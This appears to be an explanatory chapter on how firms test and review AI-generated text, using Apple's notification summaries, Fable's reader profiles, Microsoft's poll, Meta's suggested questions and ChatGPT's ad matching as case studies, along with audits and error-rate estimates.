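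Nobody can approve summaries, headlines and suggested questions written by a language model in advance, but a firm can test the model on examples before release and have people grade the results. After release, it can read a sample of what customers receive, or have software check each piece of text before it appears. Sampling is harder if the model runs on the customer's device. iPhone notification summaries are generated on the phone, so Apple's staff would not normally see one unless a user sent it in.

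### Apple's false headlines

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for recent iPhones, reached Britain in December 2024. One feature combines an app's notifications into a single summary. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* reports that within days, a summary of three BBC alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione for the murder of an American health insurance executive, but he had not shot himself. The other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate.

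A summary of New York Times alerts in November apparently read "Netanyahu arrested", but the newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A ProPublica journalist drew attention to a screenshot of the summary, which the BBC could not verify. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) describes other false summaries, which said that Luke Littler had won a world darts final before it was played and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

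These sentences contain no offensive words, so a filter for bad language would pass them all. The problem is that the summaries misstate the alerts, just as Flickr's "jungle gym" tag misdescribed a photo of a concentration camp. Displaying the false BBC headlines with the BBC's logo made the problem worse, because readers would naturally take them for the BBC's own reporting.

Apple already marked grouped summaries with a small icon and let users report bad ones, but neither measure prevented the BBC's problem. The icon had no text explaining that software had written the summary, and users could report a false headline only after reading it and recognising that it was false.

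### What Apple tested before release

Apple had published an unusually detailed test of this feature in July 2024, in its technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. Its design teams wrote specifications for summaries of emails, messages and notifications. The phone's general model did not follow them strictly enough, so engineers trained an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts the model for one task.

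A larger Apple model wrote the example summaries for this training, and software then discarded roughly nine in ten. Simple rules removed summaries with the wrong length or format, and other models checked for subtler faults, such as statements that did not follow from the original text. Engineers also noticed that the phone's model tended to answer questions or follow instructions in a message instead of summarising it. They collected many such messages, had the larger model summarise them and added the results to the training data.

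People then graded the finished product. The graders were full-time Apple employees with degrees in writing-related subjects, and each saw the specification, the original text and the summary. They marked the summary good, neutral or poor on five points:

- composition, which covers grammar, spelling and brevity;
- comprehensiveness, or whether it captured the essential points;
- groundedness, or whether the original text supported it;
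- following instructions about style and format;
- harmfulness.

A summary was rated poor if it got even one poor mark, and good only if it got five good marks. This strict rule suits news. The false BBC summary was right about two of its three stories, but a grader following these instructions would have had to fail it on groundedness.

Apple (2024) evaluated 750 summaries for each use case. The graders rated 74.9% of the notification summaries good and 10.0% poor. Three other small models did worse, with 12.9% to 48.3% rated poor. Apple therefore released the feature knowing that about one in ten notification summaries had failed its own test. The margin of error on the 10.0% figure is roughly two percentage points.

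That does not mean that one headline in ten was false, because a summary could also fail for being too long or leaving out something important. Apple did not publish separate results for the five points, so the share of news summaries that said something untrue, the figure that would have mattered most to the BBC, is not available.

A sample of 750 summaries is too small to detect rare mistakes reliably. If one summary in 1,000 contains a seriously false statement, the sample has only a 53% chance of including such a summary. At that rate, if a million phones each display five news summaries a day, 5,000 of those summaries would contain a seriously false statement.

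Apple had the resources to run a larger test. If graders checked 30,000 news summaries and found no false statements, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 10,000 contained one. At a minute per summary, the grading would take 500 hours, or about three months for one person. The result would hold only for news like that in the sample, and a major event may produce alerts unlike any the graders had seen.

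Apple tested the summaries on examples designed to make them amplify sensitive content, and reported that they did not do so in over 99% of cases. It also acknowledged that the summaries sometimes removed important nuance. For example, "Netanyahu arrested" turned a warrant for his arrest into an arrest.

The phone also runs separate models that check input and output text for harmful content. Apple's technical report mentions self-harm as a subject that always needs special care, yet a false report that a man had shot himself still reached the screen. The checks may not have malfunctioned, since news organisations do report suicides and a check for harmful content could reasonably let such a report through. Discovering that the BBC had reported no such thing would have required comparing the summary with the original alert. Apple describes using such comparisons to select training examples,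 but not to check the summaries that customers receive.

### The suspension and the return

BBC News reports in *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* that the BBC complained in December and Apple did not respond until January. Apple then promised an update to make clearer when AI had written a summary. Critics said this was not enough, because a false headline would still be false if it were labelled as AI-written. Another error, in a summary of a Washington Post alert, became public shortly before Apple changed its plan.

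On 16 January 2025, Apple suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps in test versions of its software. Other apps kept their summaries, which now appeared in italics, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025). Apple also began warning people about errors when they turned the feature on. Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta* describes a new control that let users manage summaries from the lock screen.

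Apple's graders had found more faults in summaries of messages, 15.9% of which they rated poor, than in summaries of notifications. But Apple suspended summaries of news, which organisations with large audiences were complaining about. A better reason for treating news differently is that thousands of phones may receive the same alerts and run the same model, so one mistake could appear on many of them, whereas a bad summary of a family's messages is probably seen only by that family.

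Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No test could show that, and human editors don't meet that standard either. It might have been more useful for Apple to publish a maximum error rate and evidence that the feature met it.

News summaries returned in a July 2025 test version of iOS 26 and were included in the finished system, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*. Users could turn them on or off by category of app. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that news summaries appeared in italics with the words "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Anyone switching them on saw a bright red warning that summarising might change a headline's meaning, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4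 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* quotes a more direct warning from the set-up screen, that the feature "will occasionally make mistakes".

The notice improves on an icon because it tells readers that the BBC did not write the words. The advice to verify summaries is less helpful. Apple promotes them as a way to reduce interruptions, and a reader who opens every alert to check its summary saves no time. People are also more likely to check a surprising claim, such as a report of a suicide, than a plausible one.

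User reports are also a limited form of review. Apple's help page says that people can report a response only while it is on the screen. Someone who swipes a summary away and learns an hour later that it was false can no longer report it. When the BBC first complained, Apple had not said how many reports it had received.

Apple said it had improved the summaries before bringing them back, but it does not appear to have published a new error rate for them. In its account of the models it introduced in 2026, Apple says it evaluates every feature they power, but it gives results for voices and dictation and not for notifications. It reports that in-house graders preferred the new version of the basic phone model on 45.6% of general text prompts and the old version on 23.3%. The new model is probably better at summaries too, but these preferences don't show how often either model's answers are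 false.

### A bias that no single summary reveals

In February 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics published *On-Device Foundational Biases*, a test of the model that runs on Apple's devices. The group accessed the model through Apple's tools for app developers and analysed more than 10,000 summaries, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*.

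One experiment used 200 invented news stories and varied the main character's ethnicity. The summaries mentioned that ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white, 64% when the character was Black, and over 80% when the character was Hispanic or Asian. Each summary could be accurate, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have no reason to reject any. The pattern appears only when somebody counts the mentions, as with Netflix's surplus of Raymond Burr genres.

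Another experiment used sentences about two people with different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. A careful summary would keep the ambiguity. Apple's model linked the pronoun to one of the jobs in 77% of some 70,000 cases, and 67% of those choices followed a gender stereotype. That works out to a stereotyped guess in about 52% of all cases and an unstereotyped one in about 25%.

In 900 other ambiguous situations, the model invented a connection 15% of the time, and nearly three-quarters of these inventions matched a stereotype. Google's Gemma3-1B, which is about a third of the size, invented one in only 6% of cases, so the small size of a phone's model can't fully explain the problem.

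AI Forensics wrote its examples to be ambiguous. Ordinary notifications are presumably clearer, so users would see such mistakes less often than these percentages suggest. Apple has also described a special adapter for notification summaries, which could behave differently from the model available to developers. Still, Apple could easily repeat the test before each release by changing one detail in thousands of invented alerts and comparing the summaries, without reading anyone's private messages.

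### Fable's reader profiles

Fable, an app where people record the books they read and join online book clubs, used a language model to write a short, personal description of each reader's taste. At the end of 2024 Tiana Trammell, a reader in Detroit who had just finished three books by Black authors, received one that described her as a "Soulful Explorer", according to The Daily Dot. It included praise for her interest in Black narratives, followed by a reminder not to forget "the occasional white author, okay?"

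Trammell shared the text with her book club and on Fable, and other people posted their own profiles. The Star's *Fable, a book app, makes changes after offensive AI messages* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times, quotes two profiles. One described a reader's books about people with disabilities as choices that "could earn an eye-roll from a sloth". The other included a question about whether the reader was ever in the mood for the perspective of a "straight, cis white man".

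Fable's head of product, Chris Gallello, said the company wanted a "fun sentence or two" based on descriptions of the books. Fable had also tried to stand out from similar year-end features by using AI to "playfully roast" its readers, according to Futurism's *Fable Foibles*. This probably explains much of the output, because a model told to tease readers and given only the books they read will joke about the subjects of those books, even when those subjects are race or disability.

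Gallello said that filters for offensive language and topics had failed to stop the remarks. A list of banned words would have had little to catch, because "white" and "author" are ordinary words. A filter that removed every mention of race would also have removed the compliment about Black narratives. Trammell objected to the presumption that she did not read outside her own race, and to the implication that she should. The insult depends on who receives it, so to judge the sentence as she did, a reviewer would need to see her reading list and imagine being told this about it.

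Fable at first kept the AI but removed the part of the model that roasted users. It also promised to disclose that AI wrote the profiles, let people opt out, and add a thumbs-down button for reporting problems. Some users said they were leaving anyway. Within days the company said it was removing every feature that used AI, including the profiles and the year-end reviews, which required submitting a new version of the app.

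Kim Marsh Allee, Fable's head of community, said that two users had received unacceptable summaries. That figure counts known cases, and it is unclear how Fable arrived at it. Google similarly referred to "isolated examples" in May 2024, when its AI search summaries recommended using glue to keep cheese on pizza. Such statements may be accurate, but readers can't calculate an error rate from them unless the firm also says how many outputs it examined.

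One reader suggested that Fable should hire copywriters to write a limited number of profiles and approve them all, instead of writing individual ones for 2 million users. This would replace free writing with an allowlist of approved profiles. At ten seconds each, an editor could read 500 profiles in under an hour and a half, and software would only have to choose the one that fitted each reader. The profiles would be less personal, but Deezer's playlist titles work similarly.

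Fable could also have kept the personal profiles but generated and stored them a few days before customers saw them. Staff could then have searched the whole set, as Spotify did with its listening reports. A search for "white" would have found two of the three remarks above. Reading one profile for each of 2 million users would have taken about 5,600 hours, which is a lot for a small company but not for one of Apple's size.

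### What the two firms changed

| | Apple | Fable's first plan |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Stopped summarising news in January 2025; unspecified improvements by July | Removed the "roast" |
| Display | Italics, then a notice in words | Notice that AI wrote the profile |
| User choice | On or off by category of app | Opt out |
| Review | Users' reports, which it already accepted | Thumbs-down button |

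Fable then abandoned its plan and withdrew the feature. It had much less at stake than Apple, because its members came to record and discuss books and could do so without summaries that joked about their taste. Apple had built summaries into its operating system and was promoting them as a reason to use its newest phones.

Fable made the most precise change by removing the roast, the likely cause of the problem. This would not have stopped every offensive profile, but a model that only describes someone's reading is less likely to comment on their race. Apple's closest equivalent was suspending news summaries, which worked completely for six months. Nobody outside Apple knows how much the later improvements to the model helped.

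Neither firm announced that people would read a sample of the new text before customers did. The thumbs-down button and Apple's reporting tool both rely on customers to find mistakes. This worked in Trammell's case because the profile was about her and she knew at once what was wrong with it. It works less well for news, because someone reading a false summary may not know that it is false.

### Text added to other people's work

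The BBC complained partly because Apple had attributed claims to it that it had not made. The same thing can happen whenever a platform adds its own text to someone else's article, post or video.

In October 2023 Microsoft Start, a news site and app, republished a Guardian article about a young woman found dead at a school in Sydney. Microsoft's software added a poll that asked readers why they thought she had died. Information Age's *Microsoft AI inserts distressing poll in article* lists the options as murder, accident or suicide. The same poll might be acceptable beside a review of a detective novel. The software apparently had no effective rule against asking readers to guess how a real person had died.

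Readers blamed the Guardian, and some called for the journalist to lose her job over a poll she had not written. Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback* (2023) reports that the Guardian's chief executive, Anna Bateson, wrote to Microsoft's president that the newspaper had previously asked the company not to apply experimental AI to Guardian journalism. She asked Microsoft to add a note accepting responsibility and to get the Guardian's approval before using such technology again.

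Microsoft said that the poll should not have appeared beside such an article. It switched off its automatic polls on all news and began investigating the cause. It could have made a narrower change by allowing polls only on subjects such as sport or food, but that depends on software classifying the subject correctly. Bateson's proposal would have added a reviewer who knew the article and had a reason to protect it, much as Apple lets app developers remove tags that do not fit.

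The social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to write headlines for trending subjects from users' posts, and some were false because of what those posts contained. In April 2024, over a week before Iran's attack on Israel that month, one headline reported that Iran had struck Tel Aviv with missiles. Another reported that the basketball player Klay Thompson had been accused of vandalising houses with bricks. Fans had been joking that he was "shooting bricks", slang for missing badly. X addressed such errors with a notice telling readers that Grok could make mistakes and that they should verify what it wrote.

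Comparing Grok's headlines with the posts might not have caught either mistake, because the posts contained the claim about Iran and the word "bricks". A check would have needed a second source, such as a news agency, and a rule to hold back any report of a war or a crime that that source did not confirm.

Google's AI-written headlines introduced errors even though the articles they were based on were reliable. In December 2025 The Verge reported that Google Discover, a feed of articles on Google's phone app, was replacing publishers' headlines with very short AI-written ones. One said that the price of a new games console had been revealed, although the price of the console in the article was still unknown. Google called this a small experiment, but in January 2026 it described the headlines as a feature that did well on user satisfaction.

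User satisfaction is a poor test of whether a headline is true. If a headline falsely says that a price has been revealed, readers who scroll on without opening the article may still be satisfied. Those who open it and find no price might complain, but they could easily blame the publisher, as the Guardian's readers did.

### A question about a child

A harmless suggested question can also lead to a harmful answer. In September 2026, Kalie Robins of Utah posted a video of herself and one of her young daughters singing in a car. When she looked at the copy on Facebook, Meta's AI suggested asking it, "Who's the child passenger?"

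Robins had not said the girl's name in the video, and she told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, that no earlier post on the account had made her children's names public. She clicked the suggested question to see what would happen. The answer named the girl in the car and her sister. More suggested questions followed, including one about a daughter's age. The answer to that one drew on birthday posts and birth announcements, including a newborn picture the child's grandmother had shared.

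The AI had seemingly combined posts that relatives had made over many years. Each post may have been harmless to the people who saw it at the time. A stranger could perhaps have found the posts, but would have needed to know who the relatives were and spend time searching. The suggested question provided both the idea of looking and an easy way to do it. This account rests on one person's screenshots, and it is unclear whether other viewers of the video would have seen the same questions and answers. If they did, the feature was much more dangerous than one that showed a mother her own family's posts.

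Checking only the question for names would probably miss the danger. "Who's the child passenger?" identifies nobody, so Anthropic's privacy auditor might well give it the highest score. Meta would have to generate the answer first and check it together with the question. It could also ban a class of suggestions, such as questions about the identity, age or whereabouts of children. That rule would be easier to apply to suggestions than to questions that users type, because Meta chooses what to suggest and nobody has a right to a particular suggestion.

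### Checking the text just before display

The most promising way to review this kind of text before release is to check each output automatically, because nobody has to predict what the model will write. A rejected output can also be replaced or left out with little loss, whereas an advertiser might lose an audience if Facebook withheld a category. A phone can show the original alerts instead of a summary, Google can use the publisher's headline, and an article works without a poll.

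A firm can therefore set the check to reject anything doubtful. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 news summaries are false, and that a check catches 80% of these but also rejects 10% of the accurate ones. Customers would see 20 false summaries instead of 100. They would also see the original alerts in place of 990 accurate summaries, which would take them a few more seconds to read each time. These rates are invented, and the check would probably do worse if it tended to miss the same errors as the first model, as judges of the same kind often do. It would also use some of the phone's processing time and battery.

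The check has to use the context that made the text harmful. For Apple, that was the original alert; for Microsoft's poll, the subject of the article; for Fable, the reader's list of books; and for Meta, the answer to the question. A general filter for offensive language uses none of this context, which may be why Fable's filters failed.

It would help to know what standard each feature had to meet before release. Apple published how its summaries scored, but not what share of poor ones would have stopped the launch. Fable, Microsoft, X, Google and Meta do not appear to have published a pre-release test, an error rate or a release criterion for the features described here, though they may well have tested them privately. Netflix described its tests of its judge model without revealing the requirements, so commercial secrecy is a weak reason for publishing nothing.

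## How ChatGPT matches advertisements to conversations

Since February 2026 OpenAI has shown advertisements below ChatGPT's answers to people on its free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. Advertisers describe what they sell and when it might be useful, instead of picking an audience segment such as "pseudoscience". Software then selects the conversations that fit. It has to do this within seconds, based on a guess about what the user wants and what state they are in.

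By 31 August, the advertising business had quickly grown to tens of thousands of advertisers and revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October. OpenAI doesn't show ads to subscribers on the more expensive plans or to users it identifies as under 18, partly through software that predicts age.

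### From a context hint to an advertisement

OpenAI announced its own account of the system, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, on its *Engineering* page on 21 October 2026. The main steps below come from *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, which EconoTimes published the next day, and from *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for advertisers.

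1. The advertiser supplies a title, a short text, an image and a link. It can add "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords where its product may be relevant.
2. Software turns the conversation into search queries and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses them to find possible ads.
3. A language model that OpenAI has trained further for this job interprets the conversation and nominates some ads.
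4. Other checks assess whether each ad is eligible and relevant and whether the user is likely to respond. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting, OpenAI's policies and the campaign's budget.
5. An auction chooses the winner and sets the price.
6. A last check can withhold an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

Suppose a shop writes the hint "families planning their first camping trip". A user asks what to pack for two nights in a field with children aged five and eight. The question contains neither "camping" nor "trip", so a keyword system could miss it, but its embedding would probably be close to the hint's. Matching by meaning also lets the system act on things a user has only implied, including things the user would rather keep from advertisers.

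OpenAI describes the auction as relevance-weighted and second-price. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins but pays only slightly more than the next-highest bid, as MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* explains. OpenAI does not appear to have published its formula. The usual way to include relevance is to multiply each bid b by a relevance score r. The ad with the highest product wins, and its advertiser pays the least that would have kept it ahead:

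price = (b₂ × r₂) / r₁,

where ad 1 is the winner and ad 2 the runner-up. If the camping shop bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.9 and an airline bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, the shop wins by 2.7 to 2.0 and pays $2.22. If software misjudged the conversation and gave the airline 0.6, the airline would win by 3.0 to 2.7 and pay $4.50.

EconoTimes reports that an auction tool, not the language model, determines an ad's placement and price, but a mistake about the user's meaning can still change which ad appears. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes the model as an "orchestrator" that runs auctions. Both accounts would be correct if the model starts the auction and a separate program calculates the result.

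### Past chats

Published accounts disagree about whether ChatGPT uses earlier conversations to choose ads. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quotes OpenAI's February statement that it matched ads to the current topic, past chats and past interactions with ads. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported at the end of August that past chats and memories were not used.

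Both may be right about different users. On the day Pogorelec's article appeared, OpenAI said its use of a person's "broader ChatGPT experience" depended on their country and settings. It was also opening its self-service advertising tool to businesses across Europe, where the law limits the use of sensitive data for ads.

OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* refers to "select signals" from a user's wider experience when personalisation is on. The phrase is too vague for an outsider to know what the system may retain. If a woman discusses a miscarriage on Monday and asks for holiday ideas on Friday, OpenAI's placement rules would probably keep ads out of Monday's conversation, but they leave it unclear whether that conversation could influence Friday's ads.

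### No category to inspect

A context hint is only one of several signals that ChatGPT uses to match an ad to conversations, even though it looks like the name of a category. On Facebook, an advertiser who selected a category could reach the people in it. OpenAI warns advertisers that a context hint is not an exact-match keyword and doesn't guarantee delivery in any particular conversation. The ad's audience is whoever is having conversations that the system considers suitable. Nobody has named this group, and its membership changes whenever people start new conversations.

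OpenAI could still read the hints, since advertisers have to write them down. If 50,000 advertisers wrote ten each, one person could read them all in about 1,400 hours at ten seconds per hint. Reading them would be worthwhile because a hint can be objectionable even when the ad isn't. A polite advertisement for personal loans could have the hint "people who have just lost their job". OpenAI's policies list the title, text, media and landing page among the things it reviews when an advertiser uploads an ad. The list doesn't include context hints, although OpenAI may check them too.

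Reading the hints would be a name check, so it would not reveal which conversations the system had matched with them. Advertisers can't see this either, because OpenAI gives them totals, such as views and clicks, and no access to chats. This is good for users' privacy, but it means advertisers can't catch bad matches. A baby-clothes company would surely object if its ad appeared under a question about a miscarriage, but it couldn't find out unless the user complained.

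Some advertisers can use Negative Phrases, a blocklist, to keep their ads away from subjects that conflict with their policies. OpenAI is also developing tests with DoubleVerify and IAS, two firms that check where ads appear, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The tests cover "brand suitability", meaning whether a conversation could embarrass the advertiser. A conversation about someone's debts might not embarrass a bank, but the user could still find the bank's ad intrusive.

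Advertisers can still target specific groups of people by uploading lists of at least 25,000 users. The minimum makes it harder to single out a few individuals, although ProPublica got past Facebook's minimum by adding other groups. You also can't tell from a list's size why people are on it. A list of 30,000 customers could come from a shoe shop or from a lender that specialises in people with bad credit. OpenAI would have to ask the advertiser, much as a marketplace has to ask a data broker.

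### How OpenAI reviews the ads

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, describes checks on advertisers, ads and placements. When a business signs up, OpenAI assesses whether it is legitimate and looks for signs of fraud. When the business uploads an ad, OpenAI reviews the ad and the page it links to. An otherwise acceptable ad can't lead to a forbidden product, so OpenAI would reject a food delivery ad that linked to alcohol.

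Language models and other classifiers do most of the review before an ad can run. OpenAI sends some cases to human reviewers, depending on the severity of the problem, the software's confidence and the potential harm. Ads in restricted categories such as finance may need a manual review. If the systems can't evaluate an ad or its landing page, the ad doesn't run.

The software could give a wrong decision a high confidence score, and a rule that sends only low-confidence decisions to a person would not catch the mistake. OpenAI could catch some of these mistakes by having staff review a random sample of the ads that software approved. It mentions "human oversight and calibration" in its policies, which may include such reviews.

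An approved ad may also change. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can modify headlines, resize images, translate text and alter links. If OpenAI makes these changes after the review, it needs to review the new version. A small change can make a true statement false, as Apple's notification summaries show, and an altered ad could contain a promise that the advertiser never made.

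According to EconoTimes, a different model writes a neutral introduction for each placement. Even a neutral sentence could reveal what the system had concluded about the user. For example, "Support for people managing diabetes" below a question about recipes could make the user wonder how ChatGPT had inferred their condition. A check would have to compare the introduction with what the user had disclosed.

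### How OpenAI reviews the conversation

OpenAI's placement rules keep ads out of two kinds of conversation. "Brand-unsafe" ones include hate, terrorism, weapons, political campaigning and sexual content. "Sensitive user contexts" include emotional dependence on ChatGPT, a sensitive health condition affecting the user or someone close to them, serious mental distress, grief, loneliness, unstable housing, urgent legal trouble and serious financial hardship.

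This list covers much more than the subjects that privacy law usually treats as sensitive. Bereavement is not a protected characteristic, but few people would want to see an ad while writing about it. The list is also harder to apply, because the system has to judge the user's situation as well as the topic. OpenAI considers what the subject is, whether it is central to the conversation and whether the user has disclosed something personal. Ads may still appear after a passing mention of a listed subject, and may be excluded even when the subject is presented as fiction or education.

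In a hypothetical example, three users ask ChatGPT for a mattress recommendation. One wants it for a spare room, another mentions a bad back, and a third writes that her husband has died and she can't sleep in their bed. All three want to buy the same thing, so a system that matched ads only by relevance would treat them alike. The rules should exclude ads from the third conversation and probably allow them in the first. The second depends on whether a bad back is a "sensitive health condition", and two careful reviewers might disagree about that.

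NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* questions whether a language model can recognise sensitive topics among billions of very personal questions. It can certainly recognise many of them, and the mattress example would be easy for a current model, but at ChatGPT's scale even a low failure rate would affect many people. Suppose that ads are possible in 100 million conversations a day, that 2% of these reveal a sensitive situation and that the system recognises 98% of those. It would miss 40,000 a day. If 3% of the missed conversations drew an ad, OpenAI would show 1,200 ads a day in sensitive conversations, where it had promised not to advertise.

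| | Review of an ad | Review of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Advertiser, text, image and landing page | The subject and what the user discloses |
| Timing | Before the ad can run, then monitoring | Whenever an ad might appear |
| Role for people | They can read doubtful ads first | They can test the system but not approve each decision |
| Typical mistake | Approving a scam | Treating grief as an ordinary shopping request |
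| Who may notice | Anyone who sees the ad | Usually only the user |
| Published error rate | None apparent | None apparent |

Once ads are approved, OpenAI monitors them through user reports, automatic measurements and regular quality evaluations. Its incident plan covers ads that break the rules. Staff investigate, may pause the ad in serious cases, and then use what they learn to improve the system.

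Pausing an ad is a good response to a scam, but it would do little about a misunderstood conversation. The mattress ad itself is harmless, and if OpenAI removed it, the widow's next question might bring up an ad for pillows. The company would need to find out why its software failed to detect the bereavement, then search for similar conversations, as Spotify searched its listening reports for similar faults. This would mean processing more private conversations, although software could do most of the searching.

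Users are also likely to report more bad ads than bad placements. They can recognise an offensive ad immediately, but a grieving person who is shown a mattress ad may not bother to report it, or may assume that ads are random.

### Health and finance ads during 2026

OpenAI first concentrated on ads for household goods, local services, travel, entertainment, digital products and education. By 12 August it had begun to allow some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026).

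The November version lists nine health categories that OpenAI may approve case by case in the United States. They include supplements, dental services, health insurance, hospitals, medical tests and minor cosmetic procedures. It also lists ten financial categories, including credit cards, mortgages, investing services and personal loans. Outside the United States, OpenAI generally prohibits health ads and allows financial ones only with its approval.

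OpenAI still refuses ads for debt settlement, credit repair, experimental treatments and health products that exploit distress or worries about body image. These exclusions make sense because people looking for such products are often desperate. Licensed American lawyers may advertise, including for immigration and personal injury cases.

Even when an ad for a hospital is allowed, the placement rules forbid showing it beside a conversation about the user's illness if the condition is sensitive. But the people most likely to want a personal loan include those in financial trouble, and those most likely to want a medical test include those who fear they are ill. A system that selects ads for relevance will therefore tend to favour conversations close to the ones it must avoid.

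A user who asks which credit card has the lowest fees is a suitable audience for a bank's ad. If she adds that she needs the card to pay her rent, she may be in serious hardship. The bank's bid may be the same in both cases, and she may be more likely to click in the second. If the ad system misses her remark about the rent, it could now show her an offer of expensive credit. When OpenAI excluded nearly all financial ads, the same mistake could have led to an ad for a cookery course instead.

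The case for the change is reasonable. An ad for an urgent care clinic could help somebody with a sprained ankle, and approved lenders are probably better than the ones people find by searching in a panic. Requiring licences and approving advertisers individually should keep out many frauds. But these checks on sellers don't make the system any better at detecting that a user is in trouble.

### Meta's use of AI chats

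Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise posts and ads on its apps, starting that December. Someone who chatted about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, politics, religion, philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, ethnic origin or trade union membership to choose ads.

Meta's exclusions closely resemble the categories in European privacy law. OpenAI excludes grief, loneliness and debt, but Meta does not. Meta also has to decide whether an apparently innocent topic, such as kosher recipes, reveals one of the excluded subjects.

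A ChatGPT user can compare an ad with the conversation above it. An ad based on a Meta AI chat can appear days later on Instagram, among ads that Meta chose for other reasons. An outside researcher would need to track the ads shown to users who had discussed a subject with Meta AI and to similar users who had not, and wait to see whether they began to differ.

### What OpenAI has published about accuracy

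OpenAI has updated its launch post, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), several times. In March, it reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, that users dismissed few of them, and that their relevance was improving. At the end of August, it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience were still "strong". It gave no figures either time.

Even with figures, these measures wouldn't show how well the system recognises sensitive situations. People may leave an ad on the screen because they ignore it, and a mistake that affects a few thousand of a billion users would hardly change overall trust. OpenAI could instead publish the share of sensitive conversations that its system misses in a test set labelled by people. Anthropic published comparable figures for Clio's privacy auditor. OpenAI could publish this rate without releasing any user's conversation or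 the test questions.

### Simulated accounts instead of a menu

ChatGPT has no menu of conversations that reporters could search the way ProPublica searched Facebook's categories. 404 Media, a technology news site, bought ChatGPT advertising as a test, but the totals OpenAI gives buyers don't show which conversations an ad appeared in. To see how the system responds to a particular request, an outsider has to make that request and record any ad that appears.

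In *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a sock-puppet audit, Lurie and colleagues (2026) used 91 simulated accounts and 335 prompts to hold more than 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT. They collected 3,602 ads, about one for every 35 conversations. Accounts that appeared to belong to people with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads.

Because the accounts are simulated, this is stronger evidence than a survey of real users, who might see different ads because they ask different questions. But the number of accounts limits how much the audit can prove about income. Conversations from the same account are not independent, so 127,000 conversations provide much less information about the effect of income than 127,000 separate people would.

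The audit also can't easily show why the accounts received different numbers of ads. OpenAI's software might infer income from what people write, but advertisers can also target by location and may bid more in some places. The difference isn't necessarily harmful. It would matter more if lower-income accounts received ads for costly loans than if they received more ads for shoes. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Users who can afford a more expensive plan can avoid the ads.

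SE Ranking, a marketing firm, tested 50,006 commercial prompts. It found ads on about 26% of them and judged about one in seven of those ads off topic. If each of those prompts drew a single ad, about 1,900 of roughly 13,000 ads were off topic. SE Ranking chose prompts with commercial intent, so it's not surprising that it found ads much more often than Lurie and colleagues did in their audit.

Whether an ad is off topic is a matter of judgement, and a marketing firm may be stricter or more lenient than users would be. Clicks are no better as a test of relevance. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that the ads produced clicks at a reasonable rate, but that the problem came after users clicked.

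SE Ranking's result shows that the system often misjudges relevance, but not how often it overlooks distress. Off-topic ads mostly waste advertisers' money. The mattress ad in the widow example would be on topic, even though the system had overlooked her distress.

Researchers could test whether the rules keep ads out of sensitive conversations by using pairs of prompts. One would ask for a cheap mattress, and the other would make the same request after mentioning a bereavement. At SE Ranking's rate, 1,000 ordinary prompts would draw about 260 ads. If the 1,000 sensitive versions drew 26, the rules would be keeping out about 90% of the ads that would otherwise appear. If they drew none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.3% on the true rate for similar prompts. The pairs should include indirect disclosures, such as a request to cancel a dead husband's phone contract, because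 a system that recognises only the word "bereavement" would pass a test without them.

The test needs the ordinary prompts because, without them, an absence of ads under the sensitive ones could mean only that the account is in a country with few advertisers. The researchers would also have to repeat the test, since OpenAI can change its rules and models at any time, and the ads depend on who is bidding that day.

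Testing how the system uses past chats is harder. A new simulated account has no history, and one that researchers have used for a few weeks may not resemble an account where someone has discussed their work, health and family for years. Real users could volunteer their ads, as Facebook users shared their interests with González Cabañas and colleagues. But to show whether an ad was appropriate, they would also have to share the conversation, and users with sensitive conversations would have more reason to refuse.
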